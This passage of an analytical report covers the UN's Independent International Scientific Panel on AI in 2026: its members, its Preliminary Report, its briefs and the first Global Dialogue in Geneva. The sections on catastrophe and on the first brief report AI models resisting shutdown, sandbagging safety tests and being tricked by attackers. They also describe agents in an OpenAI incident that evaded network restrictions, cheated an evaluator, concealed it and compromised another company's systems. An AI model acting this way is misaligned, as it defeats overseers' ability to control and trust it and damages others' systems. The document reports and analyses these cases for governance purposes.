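Nationality overstates the Panel's diversity, as it did the Advisory Body's. Four of the eight Africans have university posts in Europe or North America: Tegawendé Bissyandé in Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady in Zurich and Rita Orji in Canada. Hoda Heidari, who is counted under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. At least ten members work mainly for an American university or an American-owned company, although only Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer are listed under the United States.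 The limit of two people per nationality may have excluded outstanding candidates, as Rahimi-Midani had feared, but it has not kept out people who work for American institutions.

The change in employers is more striking. Of the Panel's 40 members, 31 have their main job at a university or research institute, compared with 15 of the Advisory Body's 39. Nine members of the Advisory Body worked for governments, parliaments or courts. No Panel member has a main job of that kind, although several work at state-backed laboratories. Seven Panel members work for companies, four of them at large American technology firms: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta) and Silvio Savarese (Salesforce). The other three are the co-founder of a Spanish quantum computing company, the head of a firm that advises governments on coasts, and Neznamov.

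Most members are computer scientists. The exceptions include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology; Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online; Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician; and Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The Panel therefore has a good deal of technical expertise but rather little in economics or law, which may matter when it assesses AI's effects on jobs or the concentration of market power.

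Apart from Bengio, only a few members have biographies that mention safety or alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Nickel leads research on aligning frontier AI at Meta, and Qinghua Lu has contributed to AI safety work in Australia. More members work on responsible AI and effects on society, such as Heidari, Orji, Aleksandra Korolova and Balaraman Ravindran. Others build AI for poorer countries or neglected languages, including Vukosi Marivate in South Africa. One-line biographies are a rough guide to what people worry about, but these give no reason to think that the UN set out to recruit people who fear extinction.

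No member of the Advisory Body is on the Panel. A new group could judge the evidence without defending earlier conclusions of its own, but it lacks the experience of people who spent a year on the same problems. Gill provides some continuity, since he was a member of the Advisory Body and coordinates staff for the Panel.

### Why Bengio and Ressa became co-chairs

Under the resolution, the Panel's members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Governments had no vote, though under the G77's original plan they would have elected the leadership.

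Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for helping to develop the methods behind modern AI. From 2023 he was one of the best-known scientists warning that AI might escape human control. He signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI and chaired the International AI Safety Report, an assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI systems to be safe from the start.

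Ressa came from the other side of the debate. She co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for defending freedom of expression under a government that repeatedly prosecuted her. She had argued for years that social media companies spread lies faster than facts because anger keeps people on their screens, and that democracies can't survive without shared facts. Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) links to a speech she gave at the UN in 2025 under the title "Lies Spread Faster Than Facts".

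The two co-chairs' views on present harms and catastrophe overlap, and they seem to disagree less about which risks are real than their careers would suggest. In September 2025 Ressa announced at the UN a public call for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, and Bengio signed it. After becoming co-chair, she warned in a UN statement of risks "to our species", and in June 2026 Bengio warned the Assembly about excessive concentration of power.

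### Legitimacy and independence

Governments are more likely to use a report from a body they helped to create. Oweke argues that they trust institutions that represent different countries and understand the political conditions officials work under. The IPCC goes furthest in involving governments, which help to decide its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, so they find it awkward to reject the findings afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that AI's effects are harder to measure than climate change and more closely tied to national strategic interests. That could make political support even more valuable for an AI panel.

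It also gives governments more reason to interfere. An official who helps to approve a summary can weaken an inconvenient sentence. The process is also slow. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete an assessment cycle, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced. When governments select the experts, they may prefer loyal candidates to good ones. Iran's demand for state authority over the choice of experts shows why Western negotiators worried about this.

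Governments can nominate candidates for the Panel and vote on the list, but the resolution they finally agreed gives them no right to approve the reports, so they have very little influence after the appointments. Choosing the scientists affects the science less directly than editing their reports would, because members can reach conclusions their nominating governments dislike. Gill responded to doubts about geopolitics by saying that scientists from rival countries managed to work together even during the Cold War.

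The early evidence from the Panel is mildly encouraging. Ressa told the Assembly in June 2026 that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that members from every region had reached the same conclusions on most questions. She is a co-chair describing her own group, so her account deserves some caution. She also admitted that consensus pushes a report towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Consensus gives a reluctant member more power than a majority vote would. If three or four members had reason to protect a government or an employer, they could soften a finding without persuading the others.

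For this reason the members' private interests may matter more than how governments selected them. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest in their applications, and members must keep disclosing them, but governments did not require the UN to publish these disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. They want the Panel to publish its members' interests too, and to set up a committee that can exclude someone from a discussion. Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so she is unlikely to oppose having one.

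Nothing in the resolution provides for governments to filter the Panel's findings, as they do at the IPCC, though Tucker and colleagues also ask whether they might. Their complaint about procedure is stronger. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments settles the rules on evidence, conflicts and disagreements. Oweke recalls that member states could not agree on such rules for the Panel and left the experts to write their own while writing their first report. In February the United Kingdom urged the members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish them. Five months later Tucker and colleagues still could not tell what happened when members disagreed.

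The experts organised themselves quickly. Bengio described seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to human rights, the economy and child safety. The members chose these subjects themselves, which is the most important practical effect of the Panel's independence. They ranked the groups they wanted to join, and could read other groups' drafts or attend their meetings. Most members had two or three meetings a week, and they all met in Madrid in April.

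If the G77 had won the plenary it wanted, governments that put capacity-building first would have helped set the questions, and development would probably have come before everything else. Because scientists set the questions, the Panel could give frontier AI a prominent place in its first report. Tucker and colleagues noticed that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. Those members may have swayed the others, or the 40 experts, few of them specialists in catastrophic risk, may have found the evidence worrying. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Panel has not explained how it ranked its topics.

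## The Panel's Preliminary Report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*, its first assessment of AI, on 1 July 2026. Like the Advisory Body, the Panel devoted most of its report to people whom AI already harms and to countries with little say in how companies build it. But it took catastrophe more seriously, writing that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". According to the UN's web page, the report's "central warning" is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

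### Forty authors and three months of work

The 40 members wrote the 58-page report in the three months after their first meeting in March. They met once in person, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. Three editors from the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from UN agencies helped them, and the editors answered to the Panel on questions of substance.

The members described the text as "a broad consensus", and none of them had to endorse every point. The Advisory Body had published its report on similar terms. The Panel recorded no dissents, so readers can't tell, for example, whether the members who work for Google DeepMind and Meta agreed that assurance of AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

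The Panel's job is to bring together existing research, so it ran no experiments. For the most capable systems, a lot of that research comes from the companies that build them. For example, much of the Panel's most striking evidence on hacking comes from Anthropic and concerns a model Anthropic made.

The report shows some signs of haste. The executive summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives the figure as roughly 60 per cent of employment in the United States, compared with 1940. The Panel also says that the Firefox browser's monthly security fixes surged by 1,000 per cent, but a rise from between 20 and 30 to 423 is an increase of at least 1,300 per cent. Neither slip affects a main finding, but accuracy matters because small governments need a report like this when they can't check the research themselves.

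### Eight findings and seven domains

The Panel set out eight cross-cutting findings. Four are mainly about development, two about present harms and two about catastrophic risk.

| Finding | Main framing | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them | Catastrophic risk | The top score on a very hard exam for AI rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
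| Only a handful of actors have trained frontier models | Development | Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025 |
| AI's inputs and outcomes are uneven across countries and languages | Development, with some present harms | People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers serve only a small fraction of them |
| The AI divide is about influence as well as access | Development | Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy |
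| AI needs supporting conditions to be useful | Development | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease |
| AI agents require a different kind of governance | Catastrophic risk | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| AI can erode shared reality | Present harms | False claims from AI persuaded people as well as true ones did |
| AI is transforming human rights, including children's rights | Present harms | People made sexualised deepfakes of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries |

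The evidence on distribution is the most concrete. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 per cent and all other countries together have 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. At several steps in making advanced chips, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the global market.

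The Panel used these figures to argue for a broader view of the AI divide. A health ministry that rents a foreign chatbot has access to AI, but it may be unable to inspect the system, adapt it or stop the supplier from withdrawing it. The Panel thought advanced AI had become so expensive to build that countries might have to form coalitions to pool their data, money and computers.

Computers alone would not be enough, though. The Indian screening programme prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it identified. The UN AI Advisory Body had similarly warned in 2023 that projects with enough computing power, data and talent still struggle if they ignore local experience. The Panel could support this point with many more cases.

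After the eight findings, the Panel went through seven subject areas, which it called domains.

| Domain | Main framing | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and its future course | Catastrophic risk | Progress may be speeding up, while tests and rules lag behind |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Development | Tools built for one task bring measurable gains if local conditions are right |
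| The economy | Development | Nobody knows who will capture the gains |
| Security, systems and the environment | Catastrophic risk, with elements of the other two | AI is already developing faster than people can manage its risks |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Present harms | Governments should look at how companies design persuasive systems, as well as at single posts |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Present harms | People use chatbots for mental health well ahead of the safety evidence |
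| Management and governance | All three | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few people measure whether they work |

Some of the best evidence in these chapters shows that results depend on how people design and use a system. In a 2025 trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in maths practice by 48 per cent, and a tutor that gave guided hints improved it by 127 per cent. In a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The guided tutor reduced this harm.

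The economic evidence is much less settled. Forecasts of AI's effect range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to full automation, in which output grows tenfold and wages collapse. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish studies found almost no effect. The Panel concluded that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, which gives governments some room to influence the outcome.

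In places the Panel came close to breaking its rule against prescribing policy. It wrote that the rise of AI agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. The Panel, itself a UN body, also described a dialogue platform based at the UN as "one promising option".

### What the Panel wrote about catastrophe

The Panel treated catastrophic outcomes as possible but gave no probability or date, and it did not discuss human extinction. Its main concerns were misuse by malicious people and loss of control.

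The evidence on misuse is strongest for hacking. In spring 2026 an advanced model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had already run 5 million times. On a test in which AI agents must reproduce known flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in a year. Defenders can use the same ability to fix their software, so the danger depends partly on who gets the best models first and how quickly people install the fixes.

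The Panel was much less certain about biological weapons. It wrote that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to make and use dangerous agents, but listed the true extent of the risk among the questions that science cannot yet answer confidently. This is a large gap, because an engineered pandemic is one of the most common examples of an AI catastrophe. The limit to non-military AI widens the gap, because the Panel understood it to exclude chemical and biological misuse wherever this concerns the military.

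The Panel wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". In laboratory tests, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise a test and give misleading results. For example, if a regulator tests whether a model will help hackers, the model could recognise the test and deliberately do badly, and the company would release it on the strength of a safe score. Running more tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognises those too. Researchers might learn more by examining the model's internal workings, but for closed models they need access that only the company can give.

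These laboratory results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use or whether a model could do much damage before someone stopped it. The Panel's conclusion about missing methods would matter even if the behaviour were rare, because nobody has a test that can reliably rule it out.

### The evidence dilemma

The Panel's central idea about timing is the "evidence dilemma", for which it cites the International AI Safety Report. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

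The speed of progress makes this worse. One study the Panel used found that the length of certain software tasks the best AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a government takes two years to collect evidence and pass a law, and this trend continues, the best systems will by then be able to complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long. The law will rest on evidence about much weaker systems.

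Governments can also act too early. They might block a useful medical tool, or write a testing rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The Panel wrote little about these drawbacks. Such drawbacks matter least where waiting could allow irreversible harm, so the case for acting on incomplete evidence is strongest for catastrophic risk.

The dilemma also applies to present harms. At least 24 per cent of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, although nobody has established that this is safe. Studies have found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions, and families have sued over suicides. A regulator who waited for conclusive trials would leave many vulnerable people unprotected.

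The Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggested getting evidence sooner through more realistic tests, better ways to examine models from the inside, and monitoring after release, though some delay would remain. Governments could also agree in advance how to respond if a test reveals a particular danger, so that they don't have to start negotiating after the result arrives. Leading companies already have danger thresholds of this kind, but the Panel pointed out that the companies define the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.

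### Evidence that joins the framings

Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Speakers of those languages are already at risk. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". The gap in safeguards also matters for catastrophic risk, because someone in any country could translate a dangerous request into a poorly protected language. Funding safety tests in neglected languages would therefore help address present harms and catastrophic risk while supporting development.

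The Panel also found that the global South is more exposed to misuse. Many countries rely on foreign software and have few people who can respond to an attack. Safeguards may not suit local conditions either. For instance, a safety team in California may never have tested for an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. This gives some support to the idea that experts outside the West worried more about autonomous AI in the Pulse Check because their countries depend on foreign technology.

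The Panel described a conflict between development and safety in the use of open models but did not resolve it. A country that runs an open model can keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign company can cut off its access, but users can also remove the safeguards. The Panel rated developers' ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

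### How it differs from the 2024 report

| Subject | The 2024 report | The Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend institutions | Assess the evidence |
| Loss of control | No entry in the list of risks | A risk that grows as people give AI agents more autonomy |
| Very large harms | The Advisory Body attributed fears of extinction to other people | The Panel itself warned of catastrophic outcomes |
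| Military AI | The firmest warnings | Outside the mandate |
| Computing power | None of the 100 largest clusters was in a developing country | Two countries have 90% of the power of the 500 largest |
| Help for poorer countries | A fund with a price range, a training network and a data framework | A list of options, with the comment that a global fund "may help" |
| Disinformation | An entry in the list of risks | One of the eight main findings |
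| Waiting for evidence | Governments can create an agency later if the danger grows | Waiting may make action impossible |

The Panel's report most resembles earlier UN work in its concern for poorer countries. It repeats the figure of 118 countries missing from major discussions of AI governance, this time citing the UN's trade and development body. It differs most in how it treats loss of control and very large harms.

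Newer evidence explains a good deal of that change. AI agents were far less capable in 2024, the study the Panel cites on models recognising tests is from 2025, and the hacking results date from spring 2026. But the Panel's claim that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down relies on a survey of AI deception from May 2024, four months before the Advisory Body finished its work. The Advisory Body had also written in 2023 that nobody could rule out rogue AI, so it could have given the subject more space.

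The Panel was probably freer to write about control of AI because its mandate was different. The Advisory Body had to propose institutions that governments might accept, and it found little support for a powerful agency. The Panel only had to describe the research, so it could report an alarming result without asking anyone to fund a solution. However, its mandate to assess "opportunities, risks and impacts" would also have allowed it to say much less about control.

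Bengio's influence is the hardest to judge. The Panel took the evidence dilemma from a report he chairs, and he has warned about deceptive AI for years. But he was one of 40 authors who had to reach a broad consensus, and only two of the eight findings are mainly about catastrophic risk. The finding on shared reality is just as close to Ressa's long-standing concerns as those two are to his. Most likely, the Panel took up AI agents because of new evidence and could write about them frankly because of its mandate, while Bengio influenced the vocabulary and perhaps the emphasis.

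### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks. The Panel's report is also mainly about general-purpose AI, but it discusses crop forecasts, classrooms and wages as well. A finance minister in a poor country would probably learn more from the Panel's report, while an official who has to test a frontier model would learn more from the Safety Report.

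The two reports were also written and reviewed differently. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the Safety Report, but he co-chairs the Panel with Ressa and needs the broad agreement of its other members. Many outside organisations reviewed the Safety Report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Panel left its wider consultation with outside experts until after July, which gave companies fewer chances to soften the text but also left fewer people to catch mistakes.

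The Panel has more political authority than the Safety Report, because the General Assembly created the Panel and appointed its members. But governments shouldn't treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. The reports share a chair, and the Panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including on alignment failures and the weakness of current governance. If both reports support a claim, readers still have to check whether they rely on the same studies.

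### Headlines and critics

Some of the first headlines were about catastrophe. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story, began with the claim that there are no guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The claim came from Bengio's statement in the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The Panel's own sentence about guarantees covers only whether AI agents will violate their instructions. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't indicate how likely the harm is, since science can't guarantee the safety of many ordinary technologies.

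The Jerusalem Post's headline, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, was wrong, perhaps because an editor misread Bengio's remark that "science currently cannot guarantee" safety. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) led with the pace of AI development. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw asked Ressa about the threat to journalism, and she replied that "for a decade, facts have literally been optional".

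In the two-page press release, Bengio spoke about catastrophic harm, Ressa about risks to societies and to the human species, and Gill about countries that may become dependent on systems "built without them in mind". An editor could have based a headline on any of the three, and catastrophe was the most dramatic.

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the Panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which mentioned neither designers nor objectives. He compared it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design.

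Salvaggio thinks the definition's wording matters because governments may copy it into policy, and a law that describes AI as learning and acting by itself may make it harder to hold a company responsible. He connects the wording to Bengio's warnings about existential risk, which he considers "free advertising" for the industry because they make its products sound powerful.

Salvaggio's criticism of the definition is fair, but it doesn't fit the rest of the report as well. The Panel wrote that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable", complained that companies design the safety tests for their own products, and called for more transparency so that courts can hold developers accountable. Salvaggio also approves of a passage that attributes most harm to design and deployment decisions.

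The choice of words also reflects a real disagreement. People who fear loss of control have a reason not to say that humans define an AI system's objectives, because they worry that training may produce objectives nobody chose. A definition could cover both concerns by stating that people design and train the system, and that it may still behave in ways they did not intend.

### The Panel's first two briefs

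In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised short briefs on pressing issues and named child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance as possible subjects. Its first brief was instead about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Panel, announced the brief on 21 September.

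According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the incident took place between May and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing AI agents for cybersecurity. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it and compromised parts of both companies' systems, all without a human directing the individual steps.

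Bengio said three conditions for losing control had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel offered two readings of the incident. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better security might be enough if only the first is true, but if the second is also true, more capable agents may learn to plan around it. The Panel did not estimate the chance of a severe loss of control. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, without recommending any.

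This incident was stronger evidence than the Panel had in July, because the agents damaged another company's systems. It shows that control can fail, but it is a single case and people stopped the agents, so it doesn't show that people would be unable to regain control.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel drew the wrong lesson. They say the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that agents will take harmful shortcuts if a company gives them a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They add that other frontier laboratories also report their own failures of testing and oversight as startling machine behaviour. They object, too, to the Panel's language about motives, such as a description of agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the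 sake of a group. They argue that nobody should read intentions into the text agents produce, because it is only plausible output based on training data and context.

The Panel had partly anticipated this criticism, writing that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel did not keep to this in the rest of the brief. They have a point about the language, but an agent that hides a security breach makes the breach harder to find, whether or not it has anything like an intention.

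They prefer legal liability as the remedy because it doesn't depend on contested forecasts of catastrophe. Liability suits the OpenAI incident because the company and the victim are both known. It works less well for very large harms. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay at most a tenth of the damages, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. The Panel also raised this problem, along with the difficulty of proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. Liability and safety tests can be used together, and neither side gives a reason to choose only one.

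The brief also reached people who work on present harms. *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), from Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission, treated the brief's warning as a matter of human rights as well as human control.

In November the Panel addressed development. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN), explains that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models by using existing systems, adapting open ones or developing tools for a particular task. The Panel found that data is the most reusable investment but attracts the least money, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). For instance, a country could rent computing power and adapt an open language model with carefully chosen local data at modest cost.

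This is practical advice for a government that could never afford a frontier model. The Panel's claim that countries taking this route can "sidestep many AI risks" is less convincing. They can avoid some of the risks of their own systems, such as dependence on a foreign supplier, but not attacks by people elsewhere who use more powerful models. The Panel had warned in July that poorer countries were especially exposed to such attacks. In the brief, it did call for effective guardrails on frontier models, but most of the countries it was writing for have no power to impose them.

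The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that diplomats use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" when they plan the Dialogue's next session. The next annual report is due in time for that session, in May 2027. The first two briefs covered development and loss of control, and there was not yet one on child safety, which the Panel had named in July.

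## The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the Panel published its Preliminary Report. The main written result was an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs. The common ground they listed was mostly about development, and less of it concerned human rights and child protection. Guterres and the Panel both raised frontier AI in Geneva, but the co-chairs did not include it among the points they thought participants shared.

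### Who came and how the meeting worked

The co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors to the UN. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, are among the meeting's sharpest critics. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), they saw the choice of two small countries as an attempt to move such talks away from "the usual clique of Western nations".

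More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to the co-chairs' figures in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The European Union's diplomatic service reported over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026). The day after the meeting, the co-chairs gave a lower figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Some of these figures may count registrations and others people who attended in person.

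On any of the higher attendance counts, the UN brought in countries that earlier talks had left out. If all 163 delegations came from member states, 30 members were absent. Even if all 30 were among the 118 countries that had joined none of the earlier initiatives, the other 88 came to Geneva.

The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours for statements on the first day and another 90 minutes on the second. Divided equally among all 163 delegations, that would have been about 77 seconds each. Companies, researchers and civil society groups shared a separate hour on the first day.

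The organisers divided the discussion into four themes:

- AI's opportunities and its wider effects on society
- AI divides, including capacity-building and access
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with a focus on making national approaches compatible
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

The sessions on opportunities and divides ran at the same time, so a delegate who came alone had to choose between them.

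### Guterres puts safety first

Guterres set aside "doomsday scenarios" when he announced the Advisory Body in 2023, but in Geneva he put safety first among four priorities. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared methods for checking their risks, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He also warned that people are giving AI systems more decisions to make, with less oversight.

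Guterres's most detailed safety proposal was a voluntary AI Child Safety Pledge covering any system a child can reach. Companies that signed would promise to test these systems for risks to children, under independent oversight, before releasing them, and to stop them from generating sexual images of children. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child to a person. Guterres offered no comparable list of commitments for frontier models.

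Guterres's second priority was "red lines" based on human rights, though campaigners also use the phrase for limits on the most dangerous AI systems. He said that AI must not entrench discrimination and that people must make the final decision in high-stakes cases in courts, hospitals and policing. His other two priorities were capacity for poorer countries and transparency about the energy, water and land that data centres use. He also demanded a legal ban on "killer robots", which was outside the Dialogue's civilian remit.

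### Governments and everyone else rank the problems differently

The co-chairs held six months of consultations before the meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

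More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta, and civil society groups sent more than any other type of participant. This makes it harder to read the disagreement as one between poor governments and rich campaigners, or to treat the concern for safety as a Western import. These figures also fit the Pulse Check, in which experts from outside the West worried more than Western experts about AI systems acting autonomously.

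Respondents may have meant different things by "safety", though, such as chatbots that harm teenagers or a model that evades human control. The ranking is therefore better evidence of a gap between governments and other groups than of widespread fear of catastrophe. The gap may exist partly because ministers have to fund computers and training, while campaigners more often deal with people harmed by AI systems.

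### What the co-chairs counted as common ground

López and Tammsaar released their Summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which take up about 170 words on the *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page of the UN's digital technology office (ODET).

| Area of convergence | Main framing | Share of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI holds promise for development if people weigh its risks and countries build capacity | Development | 25% |
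| Gaps in infrastructure, computing, data and skills affect who can build, govern and benefit from AI | Development | 28% |
| Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life | Present harms | 13% |
| Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate | None | 34% |

The two development points together are about four times as long as the point on human rights, though word counts are a crude measure of emphasis. The longest point is about the value of cooperation and of the UN itself.

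Safety was a separate theme in Geneva, but none of the four points is devoted to it. They address it only through a call for "interoperable approaches" and a general mention of risks in the point on development. None of them refers to frontier AI, loss of control, red lines, incident reporting or the Preliminary Report, which the Panel had presented to delegates on the first morning. People can discuss a subject at length without agreeing on it, so the absence of safety from this list shows a lack of consensus rather than a lack of interest.

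The Center on International Cooperation quotes the co-chairs as writing that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". These issues make up most of what governments would have to settle before they could agree on a rule.

The Advisory Body had hoped for more from such a forum, including a yearly meeting that could focus on risks, voluntary reports of serious AI incidents and early work on danger thresholds. Some of this came up in the session on safety, where a speaker from Latin America asked for "minimum practical compatibility" in how countries classify risks, test systems and report incidents, according to a United Nations transcript. But the proposal did not become one of the four shared points.

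Child protection did much better. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that it stood out among the recurring themes. Child rights groups had lobbied for it in World Vision's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), and G7 leaders had called for a safer digital space for minors three weeks before the meeting. It is also unusually easy to agree on, because even a government that dislikes outside criticism of its surveillance can support a rule against sexual images of children.

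### The G77 and the argument over human rights

Uruguay spoke for the G77 and China, which called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, a Dialogue that connects policy with practical help, and better coordination among UN bodies. It wanted to judge the meeting by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, money, technology and partnerships.

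The G77 also welcomed the Preliminary Report as confirmation of what developing countries had been saying about concentrated computing power and expertise. The group's reading was selective, as it did not mention the Panel's warning about catastrophic outcomes, but half of the Panel's eight findings were mainly about development.

In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, three legal scholars compared the national statements. They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the G77, Türkiye or Japan, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to AI grounded in international human rights law. They concluded that governments are divided over whether AI needs a global approach based on human rights.

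The G77 statement did not invoke human rights, but it did call safeguards against bias and discrimination "essential", along with respect for international law, so the bloc cared about some of the same harms under other names. Uruguay, which delivered that statement, invoked human rights when it spoke for itself. A statement for 134 countries can contain only what all of them will accept, so the omission may reflect the G77's most reluctant members more than its average one. Japan didn't mention human rights either, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

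The European Union sent Roberto Viola, the senior European Commission official for digital policy. Tanner and colleagues report that he warned against a race to the bottom and wanted governments to start from credible scientific evidence that experts had produced independently. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the second day's plenary that AI would develop "perhaps faster than any of us realize", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The European position drew on all three framings but relied most on rights and evidence.

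### China's organisation and America's coalition

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to remain the main channel for AI governance and to concentrate on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without pressure to take sides, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). This development argument also helps Chinese companies, since a country free to choose can buy from them despite American objections.

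Less than two weeks later, at a conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies later that year. The organization's headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI capability and narrow the "intelligence gap" with the countries leading in AI.

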